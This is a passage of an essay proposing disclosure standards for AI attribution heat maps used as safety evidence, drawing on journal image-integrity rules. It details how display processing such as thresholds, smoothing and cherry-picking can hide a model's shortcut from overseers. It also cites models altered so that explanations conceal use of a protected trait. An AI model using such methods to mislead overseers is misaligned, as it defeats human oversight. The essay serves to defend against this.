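The objection is weaker for heat maps if the main danger is an unexamined default setting or an innocent attempt to tidy a picture, because screening is good at catching those. Heat maps are also easier to check than a ten-year-old micrograph, whose cells an editor cannot recreate. An auditor with the model, the image and the code can recompute the attribution map and compare it with the one the developer supplied.

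### The rules in force now

In 2021, a working group of STM, the trade association of scientific publishers, released draft recommendations for editors who find a suspicious image. Pesquisa FAPESP's *War on Photoshop* describes the draft's three levels of severity, and Infosecurity Magazine gives more examples of the third level.

| Level | Typical problem | Usual response before publication |
|---|---|---|
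| 1 | A duplicate or slight change that does not affect the conclusions, such as extra contrast to highlight a finding | Accept corrected images if the authors acted in good faith |
| 2 | A significant change that breaks accepted standards, such as repositioned bands in a blot | Notify the authors' institution, and accept a correction if the authors can show it was a mistake |
| 3 | Severe manipulation with clear intent to mislead, including selective cropping or reporting | Reject the paper unless there is an excellent explanation, and notify the institution |

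The levels combine the type of alteration, the author's intent and the effect on the conclusions. Science Editor's *Recommendations for Handling Image Integrity Issues* (2022) reports that when members of the group presented the final version, one of them stressed that the effect matters more than the intent. An editor mainly needs to determine whether the paper's claim still stands.

Rossner (2021), in *Comments on STM "Recommendations for handling image integrity issues"*, argued that the draft should not grade problems by severity, because an editor's first steps are always the same. He proposed a decision tree in which an editor with a reason for suspicion requests the source data, checks whether the figure represents them accurately and, if it does not, asks whether the difference affects the interpretation of the data. He argued that intent matters to the university that investigates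 the author, but not to the journal's decision.

His version suits an overseer better, because nobody can tell from a heat map whether a developer chose a threshold to hide a hospital tag or left the default in place, and the tag is invisible either way. Intent does matter under US federal rules on research misconduct, which cover fabrication, falsification and plagiarism but not honest error.

STM discontinued the group in March 2026, according to its *Image Integrity Working Group* page, though Elsevier's policy still directs editors to the recommendations.

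Publishers' instructions to authors are more specific about processing. Springer's policy, *Digital image integrity*, requires authors to apply adjustments uniformly across a whole figure, including the controls. For microscope images, they must disclose any artificial colouring, threshold adjustment or gamma change in the legend, define every colour scale and give its intensity levels. They must also list their software with version numbers and make custom processing code available. The colour-scale requirement applies unchanged to heat maps, where a colour bar marked only "low" and "high" would not satisfy it.

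*Community-developed checklists for publishing images and image analyses*, published in *Nature Methods*, covers choices made before any adjustment. Authors may crop an image if this does not change its meaning, and should show several images when results vary. They may also rotate an image, but should take measurements first if the angle is not a multiple of 90 degrees, because software then has to calculate new pixel values from the old ones. For clinical pictures, *The IMAGE Statement*, a guideline proposed in 2026, recommends reporting all post-processing and includes a separate item on how authors selected the image.

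### Applying the rules to attribution maps

The distinction between linear and nonlinear adjustments is central to the journals' rules. A linear adjustment changes every pixel value $v$ by the same formula, $v'=\alpha v+\beta$, so equal differences stay equal. Gamma correction, which photographers use to bring out dark or bright areas, is nonlinear. For values between 0 and 1, it is:

$$v'=v^{\gamma}$$

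A gamma below 1 brightens faint pixels more than strong ones, and a gamma above 1 does the opposite. In the table, gamma is applied to the ten-pixel strip's positive scores after they are divided by 5. The tag is at pixel 10.

| Gamma | Pixel 2 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 6 | Pixel 7 | Pixel 10 | Tag's share of the brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1 | 33% |
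| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 1 | 45% |

Gamma correction preserves the order of the pixel values, and anyone who knows the gamma can recover the originals. But the gamma setting changes how important the tag looks. The journals' rule, which permits gamma correction if the author discloses it, therefore applies to heat maps unchanged.

The next table applies a strict reading of the *Journal of Cell Biology*'s rules to other operations on the strip.

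| Operation | What changes | Verdict under the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Stretch from lowest to highest score | The position of zero and the overall scale | Allowed without disclosure |
| Clip at 3 | Pixels 4, 6 and 10 become equal | Forbidden, because it erases differences |
| Cut below 3 | Pixels 2, 5 and 7 disappear | Forbidden, because it erases scores |
| Absolute values, then opening | The tag disappears | Forbidden, because it removes a feature |
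| Average within each region | Every pixel takes its region's mean | Forbidden, because it alters specific features |

#### Clipping and thresholds

The strict verdict on clipping is too harsh, because clipping made most of the evidence visible in Sundararajan and colleagues' fireboat image. Biologists face the same trade-off when they photograph a blot, because no single exposure suits both strong and faint bands. Springer solves this by having authors who need high contrast publish several exposures. A developer could likewise show one display in proportion to the scores and another with the strongest scores clipped.

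The rules on thresholds are less consistent. Springer lets authors adjust a threshold if they disclose it in the legend, whereas the *Journal of Cell Biology* forbids adjustments that erase information. The stricter rule is better for safety evidence, because an overseer who knows the threshold still can't see what fell below it. The argument over brain-imaging thresholds led to a similar conclusion.

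#### Scaling each image separately

The first row of the table shows a gap in the rules. Stretching the scores is linear, so an author would not have to mention it. Yet the stretching gave the strip its misleading blue pixels in Zennit's default colours, and it hides how much the tag contributes.

*Reproducible image handling and analysis* requires researchers who enhance contrast to treat all experimental conditions equally. It shows how adjusting images one at a time, instead of together, enhances them unevenly. By this standard, a developer comparing the heat maps of two models cannot scale each map separately, although attribution software often does so by default.

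#### Region redistribution

Region redistribution conflicts with the rule about specific features in several ways. When software averages the strip's scores within its three regions, pixel 5 rises from −2 to 1.75, so evidence against the label becomes evidence for it. The tag falls from 5 to 1.67, which obscures it. Pixels 8 and 9 rise from 0 to 1.67, which introduces attribution where there was none.

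The averaging applies the same procedure to the whole image, but the segmenter determines which features get their own outline, so a developer could only partly defend the software as uniform processing. That defense is weaker still for Tan and colleagues' method, which deletes highlights that fit an annotated object poorly. This resembles wiping a stray band from a blot because it is probably background.

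Biologists may draw attention to a feature with an arrow, because an arrow does not change the underlying data. The equivalent for a heat map is to outline an object over the pixel scores and print the total score for that region beside it.

#### Enlarging a coarse map

The checklists' warning about rotation applies equally to enlargement, because both create new values by interpolation. Cell biologists have long considered it misrepresentation to give an image more pixels than the camera recorded. The usual display of a Grad-CAM map turns 196 values into 50,176, so an editor who applied this standard strictly would have to reject nearly every published Grad-CAM figure.

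A ban on interpolation would be excessive, since an overlay has to match the size of the image. But developers can follow the checklists' advice by measuring before they interpolate. They should calculate any figure they report, such as the share of attribution on an organ, from the original grid, because interpolation can carry scores across the organ's border.

#### Choosing the best example

Selective reporting is the most serious of these problems under STM's scheme, but only when authors intend to mislead. A researcher who illustrates a method with its clearest heat map usually doesn't intend to mislead, but can still give readers a false impression. If a method works well on a quarter of prompts, as attribution graphs do, four randomly chosen prompts would all give clear results only about 0.4% of the time (0.25⁴). Four clear examples were therefore almost certainly selected, and are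 weak evidence of how the method would perform on an overseer's own cases.

A developer can avoid this by choosing the images at random or by a rule fixed in advance, and by stating how many maps they computed. If they also want to include an especially clear example, they can label it as one.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A micrograph shows an object that people can also see through the microscope, but an attribution map has no natural appearance. Displaying one requires choosing how to turn numbers into colours, so it isn't obvious what an "unaltered" heat map would be.

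Suppose a developer wants to show the strip in greyscale, from black at 0% brightness to white at 100%. The following three choices are all reasonable, but they give different pictures.

| Scaling | Pixels that score 0 | Pixel 5 (−2) | Tag (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score black, highest white | 29% | 0% | 100% |
| Zero in the middle | 50% | 30% | 100% |
| Absolute values | 0% | 40% | 100% |

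Pixel 5 is darker than the empty background in the first two pictures and brighter than it in the third. None of the three is the original, so an editor's question of whether someone has changed the picture has no answer. An overseer can instead ask what rule connects the picture to the numbers, and whether a reader could recover the numbers from the picture.

Heat maps differ from microscopy images only in degree. Cameras on fluorescence microscopes often record only brightness, and software adds the greens and reds later. Journals require authors to disclose this colouring and define the scale, so their rules on colour suit heat maps better than their rules on altered features do.

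Journals also assume that less processing is safer. This makes sense for a blot, because the full scan normally shows everything the camera recorded, but not for a map like the fireboat's, which is unreadable without clipping.

Finally, checking a figure against its original data establishes less for a heat map than for a blot. Rossner wants journals to define source data as completely unprocessed, which for a blot means the film itself or the full scan in its original file format. The nearest equivalent for a heat map is the array that the attribution method outputs, before software merges the colour channels. A blot's film directly records the experiment, but this array is the result of a calculation that may be wrong about the model, as when Grad-CAM highlighted parts of an image that could not affect the output. So an editor can usually approve a figure that matches its source data, but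 an overseer who finds that a display matches its array still has to check the array against the model.

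## What to disclose with a safety-relevant display

An overseer who receives only a finished heat map can't tell whether a blank area scored zero or had its scores removed in post-processing. The developer who made the display can easily check and record this. The disclosure record below is a proposal, and no regulator, journal or AI company has adopted it as a standard. Some of it builds on existing advice. Sundararajan and colleagues ask developers to be open about display choices, and one of their figures shows the predicted class, its score and the display settings alongside the picture.

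### The record, field by field

| Field | What the developer states | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction, method and baseline | Model version, class and score; attribution method, software version and baseline | Methods disagree, and a baseline can make a feature invisible |
| Signs | Rule for merging colour channels; treatment of negative scores | Evidence against a label can disappear or look like support |
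| Scale and clipping | Score that gets full colour; clipping limits, as scores and as a share of pixels | A weak shortcut and a strong one can look alike |
| Threshold and coverage | Cut-off; coverage; largest hidden score and its position | A blank area may contain the strongest evidence |
| Smoothing | Filter, width, edge rule and size of the original grid | Smoothing can move the peak or erase a small feature |
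| Regions | Segmenter, pooling rule and any regions left out | The model may not use the outlines that the viewer sees |
| Colours | Colormap, and a colour bar with the original scores | Without a bar, readers have to guess which end is high |
| Examples | Selection rule, number of maps computed and number rejected | A few clear maps are weak evidence about the rest |
| Labels | Who or what wrote each label, and its known error rate | A name can hide what a region or feature responds to |
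| Access | Where to get the raw array, the code and the model | Nobody can check the other entries without them |

The record should also give the order of the steps, because taking absolute values before smoothing produces a different picture from taking them afterwards.

The first thing to disclose is the attribution method, because everything else depends on it. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) used four methods to explain one network's prediction that a patient had diabetes. Plain gradients ranked a measure of family history highest. SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, ranked blood glucose highest and counted the patient's body mass index against the diagnosis, while LIME counted it in favour. A doctor who saw only one of these explanations could not tell how much it depended on the choice of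 method.

The baseline matters because Integrated Gradients gives black pixels a score of zero when the baseline is black, so a black tag stays blank however much the model relies on it. An overseer worried about dark markers needs to know this before taking a blank corner as evidence that the model isn't using one.

The regions field has to cover what the software left out as well as what it drew. To produce the outlines they showed to ophthalmologists, Sundararajan and colleagues grouped touching pixels into regions, ranked the regions by total attribution and kept a fixed number of them. If a region containing a shortcut ranks just below the cutoff, it gets no outline, and viewers can't tell from the picture that it was left out.

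About a third of roughly 300 papers that introduced explanation methods evaluated explanations anecdotally, according to a review cited by Rawal and colleagues. Readers can judge an anecdote only if they know how many examples the researcher had to choose from.

The same fields work for displays of language models, with different contents. For an attribution graph, the threshold field would contain the pruning threshold and both the replacement and completeness scores, and the regions field would record who grouped the features. For activations translated into text, the smoothing field would record whether anyone had condensed the text or removed contradictions, and the labels field would contain the share of the text's checkable claims that were false.

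### A worked record

Suppose a developer smooths the ten-pixel strip with the three-pixel average, treating scores beyond the edge as zero, and then hides every score below 1.8. Only pixel 7 remains visible. It is on the object, so the developer could truthfully write in the caption that all visible attribution falls on the object.

Here is the complete record for that display. The method, the number of maps and the access arrangements are invented.

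| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Prediction, method and baseline | Integrated Gradients with a black baseline; scores sum to 13 |
| Signs | Kept; one channel |
| Smoothing | Three-pixel average (30% of the image's width), zeros beyond the edge, applied before the cut |
| Threshold and coverage | Smoothed scores below 1.8 hidden; coverage 12%; largest hidden score 5, at pixel 10 |
| Scale and clipping | White at 0, full red at 2; no clipping |
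| Regions | None |
| Colours | White to red; bar marked "three-pixel average, 0 to 2" |
| Examples | Clearest of 20 maps; 19 rejected |
| Labels | The developer marked the object by hand |
| Access | Raw scores and code attached; auditors can run the model |

Only the threshold and coverage entry would alert a reader to the missing tag. The only visible pixel had a raw score of 2, but the display hides a score of 5. The entry also gives the hidden score's position, pixel 10, so an overseer can find the tag there in the original image and test it.

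The coverage figure alone is a weaker warning. Pixel 7 holds 2 of the strip's 17 points (12%) when signs are ignored, so most of the attribution is missing, but the missing part could be harmless speckle.

The smoothing entry explains why the tag did not survive the cut. The tag would have survived if the software had repeated the edge value instead of using zeros. An expert might work this out from the words "zeros beyond the edge", but most readers would not.

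All of this depends on calculating coverage and the largest hidden score from the raw map. If the developer used the smoothed map, coverage would be 18% and the largest hidden score would be 1.67, shared by pixels 5, 9 and 10. Since pixel 7 has a smoothed score of 2, nothing hidden would seem stronger than what was visible, and the entry would no longer warn about the tag. A standard for these records would have to define how both numbers are calculated.

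The largest hidden score also does little to reveal a shortcut spread thinly over several pixels. In the version of the strip with a faint scanner texture, a cut at 3 hides six background pixels that score 1 each, but the largest hidden scores, 2 and −2, are both on the object. The coverage of 41% is the useful warning in this case, so the record needs both the coverage and the largest hidden score.

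### Matching the duty to the stakes

Writing a full record for every heat map would waste a lot of time, because researchers make hundreds that nobody else ever sees. Under the proposal, they should therefore disclose more as the consequences of a mistake grow.

| Use of the display | What the developer provides |
|---|---|
| Exploration within a team | Settings and raw array, which the software saves automatically |
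| Publication | The full record, with the array and code |
| Evidence for a release decision | The full record, array and code; raw and processed maps side by side; randomly chosen examples; a rerun by someone who did not make the display |

A researcher who misreads their own map can change the settings and look again. Readers of a paper can do this only if they have the array and the code. Someone deciding whether to release a model may be able to rerun the analysis, but they often have little time and rely on a developer who wants a particular answer. The last row therefore requires an independent rerun. Whoever does it should also vary the display settings and report any that change the conclusion.

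The duty to disclose should depend on how people use a display, not on why somebody made it, because a map from an exploratory session can easily end up in a presentation to the people approving a release. At that point, the developer can complete the record if the software saved the settings, and should otherwise make the display again.

If a developer can't publish the array or the model, for instance because the images are patients' X-rays, an auditor can examine them in confidence. The developer can then record in the access field who examined them and what they checked.

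### Paired views and an undo control

A developer can show readers the processing instead of describing it, most simply by printing the raw and processed maps side by side. An interactive display can also let readers switch off each step. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend giving users control over the display settings, and suggest a separate control for the steps that tidy shapes, because those steps can make a map less faithful.

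On the strip, it matters which steps the reader can switch off:

| Steps in use | Visible pixels | Strongest pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing and cut | 7 | 7 |
| Smoothing only | All ten | 7 |
| Cut only | 4, 5, 6, 7 and 10 | 10 |
| Neither | 2, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 10 | 10 |

A control that removed only the last step would bring the tag back, but only at the same strength as pixels 5 and 9 and weaker than pixel 7, so the reader would have little reason to notice it. Switching off the smoothing makes the tag the strongest pixel and shows which step was responsible.

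The best evidence about this kind of control comes from bar charts. A truncated bar chart starts its axis above zero, which exaggerates the differences between the bars. *Truncating the Y-Axis* (Correll, Bertini and Franconeri, 2019) reproduces one from Fox News in which one bar is six times as tall as the other, although the tax rate it represents is only 1.13 times as high.

In *A Lie Reveals the Truth*, Ritchie, Wigdor and Chevalier (2019) tested a control that switches between a truncated chart and a full one while the user presses it. Four groups of 75 people rated how much better one town's access to safe drinking water was than another's, from 1 (slightly) to 5 (substantially). The real difference was small, so a higher rating meant the chart had misled people more.

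| What people saw | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Full chart only | 1.61 |
| Truncated chart only | 2.81 |
| Full chart, then truncated chart | 2.12 |
| Truncated chart, then full chart | 1.88 |

Only the last arrangement reduced the exaggeration significantly compared with the truncated chart alone. Ritchie and colleagues had expected the opposite order to work better because they thought a truthful first impression would last. But the two orders did not differ significantly, so the experiment is stronger evidence for showing people the full chart than for any particular order.

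Everyone in the two interactive groups had to use the control before answering. Ritchie and colleagues note that people often don't interact with charts, and anyone who ignored the control in the last arrangement would see only the truncated view. In a smaller laboratory study, some participants made mistakes with the control and failed to recognise deceptive claims.

For a heat map, this favours showing the raw and processed versions side by side by default, with an undo control as an extra, because reviewers can then see both without pressing anything. Software for release decisions could also require reviewers to open the raw map before recording a verdict, as the experiment did.

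### Do warnings protect readers?

Most of the record is text beside a picture, and research on misleading charts gives some reason to doubt that text can correct what a picture suggests.

Pandey and colleagues (2015), in *How Deceptive are Deceptive Visualizations*, measured how much four distorted charts misled people. They did not test warnings, but Ritchie and colleagues reused their truncated-chart test. Yang, Restrepo and Stanley (2019), in *Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers*, examined the effect of teaching people about truncation. Across five studies, 83.5% of participants judged differences to be larger when the axis was truncated, and the effect persisted after people had learned about it. Skill at reading graphs did not predict the size of the effect. PhD students were also susceptible, although those in quantitative fields were slightly more resistant when they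 had no warning.

Correll and colleagues tested warnings built into the chart. With 32 participants, they compared ordinary truncated bars with two designs that make the truncation visible, one with a break in the axis and bars and one with bars that fade out at the bottom. Neither design reliably reduced the exaggeration. The study was small and its overall result was borderline (p = 0.05), so it could have missed a modest benefit.

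In the next experiment, 25 people first typed in the values of the first and last bars and then rated how quickly the values were changing. Truncation did not make their estimates of the change less accurate, but it still led them to rate the change as faster.

Accurate text did not prevent mistakes either. O'Brien (2017), in *Interpretations of Data in Ethical vs. Unethical Data Visualizations*, gave 256 people a chart with an explanatory paragraph. Those with distorted charts misinterpreted the information more than those with accurate ones. Both groups had the paragraph, so the study did not test whether people would have done worse without it.

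Some results are more encouraging. *Misleading graphs in context*, by Driessen, Vos and colleagues, found truncated line charts less misleading than expected. *Perceptually Training Viewers against Misleading Data Visualizations with Informative feedback*, by Rho, Rau and colleagues, found that people handled misleading charts better after training with informative feedback. An organisation that reviews many heat maps could train its staff in the same way, using networks with planted shortcuts so that the trainer knows the right answer. But research is still limited, and a systematic review, *Exploring Educational Approaches to Addressing Misleading Visualizations*, found only 26 relevant articles.

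These experiments closely match the scaling and clipping entries. A reader who learns that full red means a score of 0.05 must mentally tone down a bright spot, much as the reader of a chart with a truncated axis must mentally shrink a gap. The results suggest that many people won't make this correction, so developers should put comparable maps on a common scale instead of relying on readers to adjust for different scales.

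The comparison with truncated bar charts is weaker for the threshold entry. A truncated bar chart still shows all its values, so readers can respond to a warning by discounting what they see, but they can't do that with a tag that thresholding has removed from a heat map. A note that the display hides a score of 5 at pixel 10 may be easier to use than a general warning about thresholds, because it specifies what is missing and where to look.

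Only an experiment with heat maps can show whether these disclosures help. Researchers could add two groups to the earlier test of raw and processed displays. One group would see the processed display with its record, and the other would see the processed display beside the raw map. If the record doesn't help people find a planted shortcut, or makes them suspect normal networks more often, its design needs to change.

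### Objections to the record

#### Nobody will read it

Many people probably won't remark on a problem with a display, even if they know about it. In Correll and colleagues' first experiment, 78% of participants correctly answered a test question about a truncated axis, but only 45% mentioned the axes when describing what they had done and noticed in the experiment.

Adding more text to the picture could make this worse. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that people may ignore an explanation altogether if it is too cluttered. It is better to print one line under the display and attach the rest. For the strip, the line could read "This display shows 12% of the attribution and hides the highest score (5, at pixel 10)."

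The record can also be useful even if few people read it. If the entries are in a standard format, software can compare the largest hidden score with the largest visible one in thousands of displays and flag the suspicious ones. A single auditor who reads the record can also catch a problem that everyone else has missed.

#### Raw maps also mislead

Raw displays can mislead too, sometimes more than processed ones. The fireboat's unclipped map hid most of the evidence. Correll and colleagues give a similar example, a chart whose temperature axis starts at 0 degrees Fahrenheit and makes global warming look like a flat line. They conclude that designers can't escape responsibility by following a rule such as "always start at zero". The same applies to a developer who publishes only the raw map. The pair includes the raw view so that readers can see what processing changed, and the processed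 view because it may be the only legible one.

The array itself may also be wrong about the model. Rawal and colleagues describe models deliberately altered so that their predictions stay the same but attribution methods give false explanations, which can hide the use of a protected characteristic such as race. Every entry in the record could then be accurate even though the explanation is false, so detecting the manipulation requires access to the model's behaviour. Rawal and colleagues' test checks whether the inputs an explanation ranks highest are enough to predict the model's output, and it detected all of these manipulated explanations. They developed it for tabular data, so it would need adapting for images.

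#### Disclosure can excuse distortion

The most serious objection is that a developer could publish a reassuring picture, mention the hidden tag in an attachment, and later point out that it had disclosed the tag. If people remember the picture more than the text, the developer benefits from the distortion without having lied.

Disclosure alone should therefore not be enough for a release decision. Under the proposal, if the largest hidden score is greater than the largest visible score, using raw-map values for both, the developer must change the display until the hidden score is visible. The smoothed strip fails this test because its largest hidden score is 5 and its largest visible score is 2. Cell biology journals similarly forbid authors to remove a feature from an image, even if they disclose the removal in the legend.

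Such a limit is easy to get around on its own, because a developer could leave one very bright pixel visible and hide everything else. The reviewers should also set a minimum coverage before they see the displays. The right minimum is hard to determine without experiments on readers, and it may differ between attribution methods.

The record also makes distortion harder to excuse, because it contains a claim that an auditor can check against the array, while a blank corner contains no claim that could be false. A developer who writes "Largest hidden score: 0.2" when the real score is 5 has made a false statement and has no excuse for it.

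### What the law requires today

The European Union's AI Act addresses the general problem for high-risk AI systems. Article 13 covers the information that organisations using such a system need to interpret its output, and Article 14 covers human oversight. The proposed record could help a developer with both, but it is much more detailed than either article.

Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules on high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late.

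| Type of high-risk system | Articles 13 and 14 apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market by these dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A hospital could keep using an older X-ray program whose developer never had to meet Article 13. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

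Medical devices may also have lighter duties under the Act. The European Commission can limit particular requirements for products in the part of Annex I that covers medical devices if those products' own safety laws already give equivalent protection. The same regulation moved machinery out of that part but left medical devices in it.

The Commission's guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15 would be a natural place for rules about displays, but lawmakers are trying to reduce paperwork. According to the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the regulation, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) simplifies documentation duties for smaller companies. This is another reason to have software fill in as much of the record as possible.

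The AI Office, which enforces parts of the Act for the Commission, can order the operators it supervises to give it access to their systems, explain them, and keep relevant data and documents. It can fine them for answering a request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A heat map that hid a known shortcut might fall under that rule, so developers have a practical reason to keep the raw array and the settings.

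### What developers already report

Some researchers already report parts of the proposed record voluntarily. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published scores for their attribution graphs at several pruning thresholds, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the smoothing width in a chart caption. But research practice varies widely, and many of the papers that adapted Grad-CAM to vision transformers lack the detail needed to complete even the record's first field.

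People deciding whether to use a model are more likely to read its system card, the developer's document describing a new model and its safety tests. If a card uses a heat map, a graph or translated activations as evidence of safety, the one-line warning belongs beside the display, and the full record belongs in an appendix.
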